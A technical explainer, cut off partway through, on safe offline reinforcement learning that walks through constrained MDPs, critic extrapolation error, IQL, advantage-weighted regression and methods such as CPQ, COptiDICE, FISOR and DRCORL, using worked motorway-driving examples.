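# Latent safety constraints and constraint-conditioned actor-critic methods in offline reinforcement learning

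## Learning a safe policy from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, to earn a high total reward. Normally the policy learns by trial and error, acting and then changing based on the recorded results. Offline reinforcement learning trains the policy only on existing records, which suits fields where a half-trained policy could do harm. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where nobody would let such a policy treat patients but treatment histories already exist. In safe offline reinforcement learning, each recorded step has both a reward and a cost, which is a penalty for breaking a safety rule. The trained policy has to earn reward while keeping its total cost under a limit.

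For a car on a motorway, the state $s$ consists of its speed, its position in the lane and the positions of the vehicles around it. An action $a$ is a steering angle together with a throttle or brake setting. The reward $r$ at each step is the distance covered, and the cost $c$ is 1 if the car is off the road or too close to another vehicle, and 0 otherwise. One trip is an episode, and the cost limit $\kappa$ is 10. The records come from human drivers, some patient and some impatient. Researchers call whatever produced the data the behaviour policy, though it is often a mixture of several policies. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), who introduced CCAC in *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that self-driving data often come from many drivers with different policies.

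### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical form of such a task is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the DSRL benchmark, build it from a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability of each next state $s'$, a reward function, a cost function with values between 0 and some maximum, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the car came to be there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. The problem is then

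$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big] \le \kappa,$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over episodes in which $\pi$ does the driving.

Offline, $P$ is unknown, and the only evidence about it is a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of transitions $(s, a, r, c, s')$. For example, one transition might record a car at 110 km/h with a lorry 30 metres ahead (the state), a slight turn to the left (the action), 3 metres of progress (the reward), a cost of 0, and the state a tenth of a second later. It does not show what would have happened if the car had braked. Many formulations therefore add a second constraint. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced LSPC, requires the Kullback-Leibler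 (KL) divergence $D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_b)$ between the new policy and the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ to stay below a tolerance. The KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

### An average limit and a limit on every step

The cost limit $\kappa$ in the CMDP applies to the average cost over episodes. A policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 100 in the tenth has an expected cost of 10, so it satisfies a limit of $\kappa = 10$, as does a policy that incurs a cost of exactly 10 in every episode.

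*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example. An agent can go left any number of times before going right, and each move left adds one unit of reward and one of damage. If the damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode ends with exactly 5 units of damage. If only the expected damage must stay at or below $c$, the best policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ at every step, which is 5/6 for $c = 5$. About 17% of episodes then end with no damage, and about 13% end with more than double the limit. Both policies earn the same average reward.

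One stricter requirement, included in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that the episode's total cost must stay under the limit with probability 1. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two others, one that forbids a set of unsafe states and one that limits the cost at each time step. With a suitable cost function, a constraint on expected cost also limits the probability of leaving a safe set, according to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but constraining expected cost and constraining that probability remain different problems.

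*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the limit on average cost a soft constraint and the requirement of no violation at any step a hard constraint. Setting $\kappa = 0$ in the soft constraint does not work in practice as a way to impose the hard one. Costs are never negative, so a policy would qualify only if its estimated future cost were exactly zero, and a neural network's estimate almost never is. Some states also leave no safe option. A car doing 120 km/h ten metres behind a stationary lorry will violate the constraint whatever its policy. A state is feasible if some policy can avoid every future violation from there, and a hard constraint makes sense only in feasible states. LSPC and CCAC both start from the soft constraint, which a policy can meet and still have an occasional trip with a very high cost.

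### Critics, actors and the Bellman update

Actor-critic methods divide the work between networks. The actor is the policy. The critics estimate what follows from an action: the reward critic $Q_r(s,a)$ estimates the future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, and the cost critic $Q_c(s,a)$ does the same for cost. Both rest on the Bellman equation, which splits the future into one step and the rest:

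$$Q_f(s,a) = f(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',\,a' \sim \pi}\big[Q_f(s',a')\big], \qquad f \in \{r, c\}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, gives less weight to later rewards and costs. Each critic update takes a recorded transition, computes the right-hand side as a target, and moves the critic's output towards it. Suppose the car pulls out too close to another vehicle, for a cost of 1, and the cost critic estimates the future cost from the next state as 4. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 4 = 4.96$. If the critic currently outputs 3 for pulling out, the update raises that value. Critic updates alternate with actor updates, which shift the actor's parameters towards actions with high $Q_r$ whose $Q_c$ stays within the limit.

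The limit $\kappa$ applies to the undiscounted sum of costs, but a critic with $\gamma = 0.99$ discounts a violation 200 steps ahead to about 0.13 of its full cost. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *C2IQL*, treat this mismatch as an obstacle to performance and train a separate model to recover undiscounted costs from discounted ones.

### Why critics misjudge actions outside the data

In the Bellman target, the state $s'$ comes from the dataset but the action $a'$ comes from the current policy. If no driver ever took $a'$ in a state like $s'$, the pair is out-of-distribution, and the critic's output there is an extrapolation not corrected by any record. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this mistake extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They attribute it to missing data, to biased estimates of the environment from a finite sample, and to training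 that weights pairs by how often they occur in the dataset instead of how often they would occur under the current policy.

Their experiments used a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, and an actor-critic algorithm called DDPG. In one experiment, two agents trained simultaneously with the same algorithm and data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did clearly worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent trained on a dataset of a million transitions from an expert soon began choosing actions the expert never took. Its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

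These errors can go in either direction, but maximisation favours overestimates. Suppose the recorded actions in some state are worth 5.0 and 5.2, and an unrecorded swerve across two lanes is worth 1 but the reward critic estimates it at 9. An actor that maximises $Q_r$ picks the swerve, the 9 enters the Bellman target for the previous state, and the error spreads to earlier states. Online, the car would try the swerve and the next update would lower the estimate, but offline, as Levine and colleagues explain, nothing corrects it and the errors accumulate over training.

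Distribution shift also affects which states a policy visits after training. A policy that drifts slightly out of its lane reaches positions the drivers never occupied, where its next action is even less reliable. Levine and colleagues show that the expected number of mistakes in imitation learning can grow as $H^2\epsilon_0$ over $H$ steps, where $\epsilon_0$ is the error rate per step, even if every recorded state is labeled with the correct action. The growth is only $H\epsilon_0$ if the learner can collect corrections in the states it reaches. For an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, these expressions give 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes.

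For safety, the direction of the error matters. If the reward critic underestimates a good overtaking manoeuvre, the car stays behind the lorry and arrives later. If the cost critic estimates a manoeuvre's future cost at 9 when it is really 14, the manoeuvre passes a limit of 10 and the car performs it. Because the policy searches many manoeuvres for high reward, it also finds such mistakes more often than the error rate for a single manoeuvre would suggest. For example, twenty unrecorded manoeuvres might each have a true cost of 14 and independent estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 4. Each has a 16% chance of appearing to cost 10 or less, but the chance that at least one does is about 97%.

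If the critic overestimates cost, the policy becomes too cautious and earns less reward. Liu and colleagues saw both excessive caution and violations of the cost limit when they tested safe offline methods on DSRL. Constraints penalised Q-learning (CPQ), which relies on a cost critic, averaged 12.5 times the cost limit on one task with a simulated car and buttons. On the self-driving tasks, it incurred almost no cost but earned almost no reward. They attribute the inconsistent results of critic-based methods to the difficulty of estimating safety accurately, because a small bias that would hardly matter in ordinary offline learning can push a policy over a limit.

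### Implicit Q-learning

One remedy is never to ask a critic about an unrecorded action during training. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, introduced, does this with a third network, $V(s)$, that estimates the value of a state. Two losses train the networks:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

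$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the first loss, actions better than $V(s)$ have weight $\tau$ and worse ones have weight $1-\tau$. The value that minimises the loss is called the $\tau$-expectile. It is the ordinary mean at $\tau = 0.5$ and moves towards the value of the best recorded action as $\tau$ rises above 0.5.

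Suppose that drivers behind a slow lorry equally often braked, with $Q_r = 2$, followed at a distance, with $Q_r = 4$, or overtook, with $Q_r = 9$. The mean is 5. The expectile is 6.2 at $\tau = 0.7$, 7.9 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 8.9 at $\tau = 0.99$. It never exceeds 9, the value of the best action any driver took. Kostrikov and colleagues prove more generally that as $\tau$ approaches 1, the learned value approaches that of the best policy which uses only actions the behaviour policy might take. Values of $\tau$ close to 1 also make the optimisation harder, so they tune $\tau$, and used 0.7 or 0.9 on their main benchmarks.

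IQL uses two networks to keep lucky outcomes from inflating an action's estimated value. For example, a driver may cut in sharply and avoid a crash because the car behind happened to brake. An upper expectile placed directly in the Bellman target would give such lucky cases too much weight. IQL therefore takes the expectile over actions only, and its second loss averages over the possible next states.

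The method can also join good parts of different recordings. On a set of ant-maze tasks where few or no recordings reach the goal efficiently, Kostrikov and colleagues report a total score of 378.0, compared with 125.3 for a method that makes only one step of improvement over the behaviour policy.

The same method can estimate cost with the asymmetry reversed. Koirala and colleagues do this in LSPC and describe the loss as a way to discourage underestimating cost. The protection against underestimation comes from using only recorded actions, while the reversed expectile itself lowers the estimate. For recorded actions with future costs of 1, 3 and 8, the mean is 4, but the reversed expectile at $\tau = 0.9$ is 1.8. This estimate describes a policy that keeps choosing nearly the lowest-cost recorded action, so a policy that later takes higher-cost actions to gain reward will incur more cost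 than estimated.

### Advantage-weighted regression

IQL yields critics, and a policy still has to come out of them. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), from Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, gets one by imitating the dataset unevenly. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better an action is than the average for its state; IQL computes it as $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, with the expectile in place of the average. The policy then maximises

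$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

Peng and colleagues derive the formula by looking for the policy with the greatest expected improvement over the behaviour policy, subject to a bound on the KL divergence between them. The solution is proportional to $\pi_b(a \mid s)\exp(A(s,a)/\beta)$, and fitting a network to it gives the weighted imitation above. If an action has zero probability under the behaviour policy, it also has zero probability in this solution, whatever value a critic assigns to it.

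The temperature $\beta$ sets how selective the imitation is. In the lorry example, with $V = 7.9$, the advantages are about $-5.9$, $-3.9$ and $1.1$. At $\beta = 4$ the weights are 0.23, 0.38 and 1.31, so overtaking receives 68% of the total weight, compared with 99% at $\beta = 1$. Exponential weights can become very large and destabilise training, so Peng and colleagues cap them. Kostrikov and colleagues set the cap at 100.

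### The conditional variational autoencoder

Weighted imitation still depends on which action distributions the policy network can represent. IQL's standard policy is Gaussian, a single bell curve over actions. If half the drivers in the dataset steer left around an object in the road and half steer right, the best-fitting bell curve is centred on steering straight into the object.

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) can represent both choices. Its decoder $p(a \mid s, z)$ turns a state and a latent vector $z$ into an action, so that some values of $z$ can mean left and others right. During training an encoder $q(z \mid s, a)$ looks at the recorded action and proposes values of $z$ that would reproduce it. Afterwards $z$ can come from a fixed prior $p(z)$, normally a standard normal distribution, and the decoder produces actions like those in the data. The exact likelihood of an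 action is hard to compute, so training maximises a quantity that never exceeds its logarithm, the evidence lower bound:

$$\log \pi_b(a \mid s) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid s,a)}\big[\log p(a \mid s,z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid s,a)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder for diverging from the prior, which keeps the decoder usable when $z$ comes from the prior alone.

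A numerical example shows the trade-off between the KL term and reconstruction. Suppose the recorded steering is $-0.30$, a left turn, and the decoder's output has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the encoder ignores the action and returns the prior, the KL term is 0, but the decoder has no information about the turn's direction and produces 0. The log-likelihood and the bound are then both $-3.1$. If the encoder instead returns a distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the decoder reconstructs $-0.25$ (treated here as the same for every sampled $z$), the KL term rises to 0.82, the log-likelihood to 1.26, and the bound to 0.44. Training therefore favours the second encoder. The objective does not distinguish careful drivers from reckless ones, so a CVAE trained on all the records reproduces both.

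### DSRL and its measures

Most experiments in this field use DSRL, a collection of datasets that Liu and colleagues published in 2023. It covers 38 tasks and more than 75,000 trajectories from three simulators. In the 21 SafetyGymnasium tasks, simulated robots reach goals, press buttons, push objects or run under a speed limit. The eight BulletSafetyGym tasks have shorter episodes and more kinds of robot, including drones. The other nine tasks come from MetaDrive, a driving simulator with varied roads and traffic.

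To collect the data, Liu and colleagues trained expert policies under many different cost limits, pooled their trajectories, and removed some where many had similar total reward and cost. Each dataset therefore mixes safe and unsafe behaviour, and the trajectories with the highest reward often also have high cost. As a result, a policy that simply imitated all the data averaged 2.09 times the cost limit on three MetaDrive tasks. One that imitated only the safe trajectories earned less than half the reward and still averaged 1.2 times the limit, because it reached 3.25 times the limit on one task.

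Those figures are normalised costs: episode cost divided by the cost limit, with a small constant added to both so that a limit of zero causes no trouble. An average of 1 or less counts as safe. Normalised reward is

$$\frac{R_\pi - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}},$$

where $R_\pi$ is the policy's average episode reward and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest episode rewards on record for the task. Some tables multiply it by 100. If recorded trips earn between 50 and 450, a policy that averages 250 in reward and 8 in cost under a limit of 10 scores 0.5 and 0.8.

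The original benchmark averages each score over three cost limits, three random seeds and 20 evaluation episodes. This averaging can hide failures. For example, normalised costs of 0.6, 0.7 and 1.6 at the three limits average to 0.97, which counts as safe even though the policy exceeded one limit by 60%. Later papers do not all follow the same protocol.

All the methods tested on DSRL can use the same cost labels. A method can use them to choose which records to imitate, train critics, limit the actor's range of actions, or screen actions just before execution. LSPC confines the policy to a latent space trained on low-cost actions, while CCAC gives its critics and actor the remaining cost budget as an input. Both also train cost critics, as many older methods do, so it is useful to compare methods by where in training or deployment they use cost information.

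## Methods that constrain the policy by a cost estimate

### Lagrangian methods

A direct way to use a cost critic is to charge the policy for the cost it predicts. Lagrangian methods subtract estimated cost from estimated reward at an exchange rate $\lambda$, called the multiplier, and adjust $\lambda$ during training:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_r(s,a)-\lambda\,(Q_c(s,a)-\kappa)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)\le\delta.$$

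The last condition keeps the policy within a distance $\delta$ of the behaviour policy. The multiplier rises when the policy's cost $C$ exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) gives the update in its usual form, with a learning rate $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(C-\kappa)\big).$$

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, the two Lagrangian methods in DSRL, add a Lagrange multiplier to existing offline algorithms. BCQ generates actions with a model of the behaviour policy and perturbs them slightly towards higher reward. BEAR penalises a statistical distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. In both methods, Liu and colleagues replaced the plain multiplier update with a PID controller, a feedback rule. Its three terms respond to the current violation, the accumulated violation and the trend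 in cost, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) explains.

One update of the plain rule shows how underestimating the cost causes harm. Let $\kappa = 10$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.05$. The policy currently squeezes past lorries, which has a future reward of 30 and a true future cost of 14. Following the lorry would have a reward of 24 and a cost of 4. Squeezing past therefore scores $30 - 0.5\times 14 = 23$, and following scores 22. With the correct cost, the update raises $\lambda$ to $0.5 + 0.05\times(14 - 10) = 0.7$. The scores become 20.2 and 21.2, so the policy switches to following.

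If the cost critic estimates the manoeuvre's cost at 9 instead of 14, the same update lowers $\lambda$ to 0.45. Squeezing past then scores about 26 and following about 22. The underestimate affects the scores directly as well as through $\lambda$. With correct costs, following scores higher when $\lambda$ is above 0.6, but with the underestimate $\lambda$ must be above 1.2. Because 9 is below the limit, $\lambda$ keeps falling by 0.05 per update and reaches zero after ten updates. From then on, the policy is not penalised for a manoeuvre whose true cost is 40% above the limit.

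An online learner would drive, record a cost of 14 and raise $\lambda$ again, but an offline learner has only an estimate of $C$. Even with online data, an actor can exploit errors in the cost critic. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an online Lagrangian baseline in which the actor pushed the cost critic's estimates to about $-800$, although true values lay between 0 and 100. The baseline's reward then collapsed. A floor at zero prevents impossible negative estimates, but it doesn't correct an estimate of 9 when the true cost is 14.

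Even with accurate cost estimates, the policy can oscillate. Once it follows the lorry at a cost of 4, $\lambda$ drops from 0.7 to 0.4 and the policy goes back to squeezing past. The best solution under the average limit squeezes past on 60% of trips, for a mean cost of exactly 10, but the updates swing around it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces such switching to the multiplier's objective, $\lambda(\kappa - C)$, which is linear in $\lambda$ when the policy is fixed. Setting $\lambda$ to zero minimises this objective when the cost is below the limit, and setting it to the largest permitted value does so when the cost is above. PID control damps the oscillation but adds settings to tune.

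*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) argues that the two constraints can conflict. If the records mix safe and reckless driving, a policy that matches them closely will drive recklessly some of the time. Deleting the reckless trips removes the conflict, but it also removes many high-reward actions that a good policy could have combined with safe ones. Zheng and colleagues add that the reward values, cost values and policy are all learned from one another's outputs, so a small error in any of them can spread to the rest.

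Lagrangian methods are still used. *LexiSafe* (2026) trains its cost values on recorded actions, much as IQL trains reward values, and uses an asymmetric loss intended to avoid underestimating cost.

### CPQ

Xu and colleagues built CPQ, short for constraints penalised Q-learning, around a different use of the cost critic. The critic's output decides only whether an action passes a test, and training deliberately makes unfamiliar actions fail it. The cost critic minimises

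$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,c,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-c-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}Q_c(s',a')\big)^2\Big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary Bellman error. The second, with weight $\alpha$, raises the estimated cost of actions from $\nu$, a distribution of out-of-distribution actions. To find these, CPQ samples several actions from the current policy and passes each through the encoder of a CVAE trained on the dataset. The encoder's output stays close to the prior for actions similar to those in the dataset, so CPQ treats an action as out-of-distribution if the KL divergence between the two exceeds a threshold. CPQ uses the CVAE only to detect such actions, whereas LSPC uses one to generate actions.

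An automatic rule stops raising $\alpha$ once the average estimate for these actions reaches 1.5 times the cost limit $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 10$, an unrecorded swerve whose cost the critic would otherwise have estimated at 9 gets an estimate closer to 15 and fails the test.

The reward critic then learns only from next actions that pass:

$$Q_r(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{Q_c(s',a')\le\kappa\}\,Q_r(s',a')\big].$$

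An action that fails contributes zero. Zero is pessimistic only because Xu and colleagues assume rewards are never negative; in a task with negative rewards, it could make an unsafe action look attractive. The actor maximises the same product of indicator and reward value. The method sets no separate limit on the policy's distance from the behaviour policy, so the policy need not reproduce the proportions of careful and reckless driving in the data.

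Zheng and colleagues object that inflating costs distorts the value function and may make it generalise poorly. Xu and colleagues call their own cost critic "distorted" because its inflated values extend to familiar actions near the edge of the data. It worked badly in a Lagrangian update in their preliminary experiments, so they use it only for a yes-or-no test.

The Bellman update can also pass the distortion back to earlier actions. Suppose a recorded, cost-free action leads to state $s'$, where the policy still proposes the swerve. The estimate of 15 for the swerve gives the recorded action a cost target of $0.99\times 15 = 14.85$. That action then fails the test too, even if a better choice in $s'$ would have kept the future cost at 4. The test also magnifies small errors. When the next action has a future reward of 40, a cost estimate of 9.8 adds 39.6 to the reward target, while an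 estimate of 10.2 adds nothing. This is one plausible reason why CPQ earned so little reward on DSRL's driving tasks. Its high costs on other tasks suggest that the detector also misses some dangerous actions.

The test also compares future cost with the full limit $\kappa$ in every state, so a car that has already used 8 of its 10 units may still take an action with an estimated future cost of 9. CCAC uses the remaining budget instead.

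### COptiDICE

Lagrangian methods and CPQ both estimate the cost of individual actions. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, instead estimate how often the best safe policy would visit each state-action pair. A policy's stationary distribution is

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}\{(s_t,a_t)=(s,a)\}\Big],$$

the discounted share of its time that it spends on each pair. The dataset has a distribution $d^{\mathcal{D}}$ of its own, and the correction $w(s,a)=d^{\pi}(s,a)/d^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)$ converts one into the other. If close overtaking makes up 2% of the records but would make up 5% of the new policy's driving, its correction is 2.5.

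A new policy's average cost per step equals the dataset average of $w(s,a)\,c$, so it can be computed from existing data using the corrections $w(s,a)$. For example, if a dataset has equal numbers of braking, following and overtaking steps, with mean costs of 0, 0.1 and 0.4, its average cost is about 0.17 per step. A policy with corrections of 0.3, 1.2 and 1.5 for those three kinds of step has an average cost of $(0+0.12+0.6)/3 = 0.24$.

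COptiDICE looks for the distribution $d$ that solves

$$\max_{d\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}_{d}[r]-\alpha D_f(d\,\|\,d^{\mathcal{D}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{d}[c]\le\hat c,$$

where $\hat c$ is a cost limit per step and $D_f$ is a divergence that penalises distance from the data. A further constraint requires the flows to balance: the time spent in a state has to match the episodes that start there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Without it, $d$ could put all its weight on rewarding states that no policy can reach so often.

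Each constraint gets a multiplier, $\lambda$ for cost and $\nu(s)$ for the balance in state $s$. The function $\nu$ then plays the part of a state value, and the quantity $e(s,a)=r-\lambda c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s)$ that of an advantage. For given multipliers, the best correction has a closed form. If the divergence uses $f(x)=\tfrac12(x-1)^2$, it is

$$w(s,a)=\max\big(0,\;1+e(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

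With $\alpha = 2$, an advantage of 1 gives a correction of 1.5, and an advantage of $-3$ gives zero. A single convex minimisation over $\lambda$ and $\nu$ replaces the three coupled problems for actor, critic and multiplier. All the averages are over recorded transitions, so no update depends on an unrecorded action. After the minimisation, the policy is extracted by weighted imitation, with $w$ as the weight.

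The multiplier still depends on an estimated cost, and Lee and colleagues explain why an error in this estimate matters more than an error in the reward estimate. A reward estimate can be off by a constant and still rank actions correctly, but the cost estimate has to be right in absolute terms because the algorithm compares it with a fixed limit. They therefore replace the estimate with an upper bound. They consider all reweightings of the dataset that are within a chosen KL divergence of the original and consistent with the flow balance, find the one that gives the highest estimate of the policy's cost, and require that estimate to stay within the limit.

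They tested the upper bound on 10,000 small random CMDPs with a cost limit of 0.1. When the data came from a policy with a cost of 0.11, every method without the bound, including a plain version of COptiDICE, violated the limit badly because it stayed close to that unsafe policy. The version with the bound generally met the limit, although it gave up reward when the dataset was very small. The protection depends on the chosen divergence, since a small one leaves little margin and a large one makes the policy cautious. Zheng and colleagues separately caution that DICE methods learn by reducing a Bellman residual, which may lead to inferior results.

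### FISOR and the reachability value

FISOR, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, has no cost limit to compare anything with. It aims at the hard constraint of no violation at any step and borrows its central quantity from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory. Let $h(s)$ be positive when state $s$ violates the safety rule and zero or negative otherwise. The reachability value is the worst future violation under the safest policy:

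$$V_h^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t\ge 0} h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

The action version, $Q_h^*(s,a)$, fixes the first action to $a$. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls a learned estimate of it a hazard critic. For a car that has to keep 10 metres from other vehicles, $h$ could be 10 minus the gap in metres. If the gap under the safest driving goes from 30 to 14 to 12 and back to 25, the value is $-2$, so the car remains safe with 2 metres to spare. If the gap shrinks to 7 metres even under the safest driving, the value is 3 and the state is infeasible.

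Small errors affect the classification of states less with a hazard critic than with a cost critic. A hazard estimate of $-1.9$ instead of $-2$ still classifies a state as feasible, whereas a cost critic would have to output almost exactly zero. Zheng and colleagues compared the two in a navigation task with two hazards, where the cost critic, with a threshold of 0.001, marked far too much of the space as infeasible. Replacing the hazard critic with a cost critic also lowered FISOR's reward on all eight BulletSafetyGym tasks.

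FISOR trains the hazard critic with the feasible Bellman update:

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\}.$$

The maximum carries the worst violation backwards, whereas an ordinary critic adds up costs. If $h(s)=-4$, $V_h(s')=3$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the target is 2.93. The state value should be the lowest $Q_h$ that any action achieves, but minimizing over all actions would select unrecorded ones whose hazard is wrongly estimated as low. FISOR therefore reverses IQL's expectile loss to approximate the minimum over recorded actions. The resulting low estimate is risky for ordinary cost but appropriate here, because a state counts as feasible if at least one recorded action leads to safety.

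DSRL records costs but not distances to a violation, so Zheng and colleagues set $h$ to $-1$ for a step without cost and to 25 for a step with cost. They chose 25 because it kept the critic's average output near zero, which they could check without running the policy.

With a discount factor, a value below the zero threshold no longer guarantees that a violation can be avoided. Learning needs the discount because, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the undiscounted update is not a contraction, so repeated updates might not converge to a single solution. For an unavoidable violation $n$ steps ahead, the discounted value is $-1+26\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this becomes negative at 325 steps, and the state then counts as feasible even though the violation is unavoidable. If violations had a value of 1 instead of 25, this would happen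 at 69 steps.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object to discounted methods in general because values shrink with distance and, in some formulations, the threshold has no exact meaning. They replace the value with a series of binary classifiers. A transition counts as a positive example for $k$ safe steps if it causes no violation and ends in a state classified as safe for $k-1$. The targets are always 0 or 1, so they cannot shrink. But a wrongly excluded state is never restored, and its exclusion can cause earlier states to be excluded too, so Wang and Zhang protect states from which a recording shows enough safe steps. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) keeps the discount and changes the operator so that its fixed point has the exact reachability meaning.

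With the hazard critic fixed, FISOR gives the policy a separate objective on each side of the threshold. In a feasible state, it maximises reward among actions with $Q_h\le 0$. In an infeasible state, it ignores reward and minimises the worst violation. The solution is weighted imitation, $\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_b(a\mid s)\,w(s,a)$, with

$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}\exp(\alpha_1 A_r(s,a))\,\mathbf{1}\{Q_h(s,a)\le 0\} & \text{if } V_h(s)\le 0,\\ \exp(-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)) & \text{if } V_h(s)>0.\end{cases}$$

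Here $A_r$ is the reward advantage, $A_h = Q_h - V_h$ is the hazard advantage, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ control how selective the imitation is. A recorded overtaking manoeuvre with the highest reward in its state gets zero weight if its hazard value is 3. Neither critic is trained using the policy's output, so the method avoids the feedback that destabilises Lagrangian methods.

The policy is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an action remains. Training adds noise $z$ to a recorded action and fits a network $z_\theta$ to predict that noise, with loss $w(s,a)\,\|z-z_\theta(a_t,s,t)\|^2$, where $a_t$ is the noisy action at noise level $t$. Zheng and colleagues prove that this weighting yields the policy above without the extra classifier that guided diffusion usually needs. Like a CVAE, a diffusion model can keep left and right turns around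 an object as separate choices. At each environment step, FISOR samples 16 candidate actions and executes the one with the lowest estimated hazard.

On six simulated-car tasks, removing the objective for infeasible states raised the cost every time and took five tasks over the limit. Replacing the diffusion model with a Gaussian policy did the same. FISOR selects actions slowly because each candidate needs many denoising steps. It is also sensitive to errors in the exponent. At its setting of $\alpha_1=3$, overestimating an advantage by 1 multiplies its weight by about 20, up to a cap. Keswani and colleagues prove that the variance of advantage-weighted updates depends exponentially on such errors. FISOR also can't adjust to a looser cost limit, so a user who would accept a cost of 10 gets the same policy as one who accepts none.

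### DRCORL

DRCORL again limits average cost, but uses its diffusion model only during training. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind CCAC, introduce the method in *Don't Trade Off Safety*. They first train a diffusion model to imitate the behaviour policy. The actor is a Gaussian policy that produces an action in one pass. During training, a penalty on the KL divergence $D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)$ pulls its actions towards those that are likely under the diffusion model. With the divergence in this direction, the penalty is large for actions that the data lack but small for leaving out some that they contain. The Gaussian can therefore settle on steering left around the object, whereas ordinary imitation would centre it on the object.

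The cost estimate determines which gradient updates the actor. With $\kappa=10$ and a slack of 2 on either side, an estimated cost below 8 means that training pursues reward alone, and one above 12 means that it only reduces cost. In between, it combines the reward gradient $g_r$ with the gradient $g_c$ that lowers cost. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, DRCORL averages them. Otherwise it first removes from each the part that opposes the other:

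$$g=\tfrac12\Big(g_r-\frac{g_r\cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c\Big)+\tfrac12\Big(g_c-\frac{g_c\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r\Big).$$

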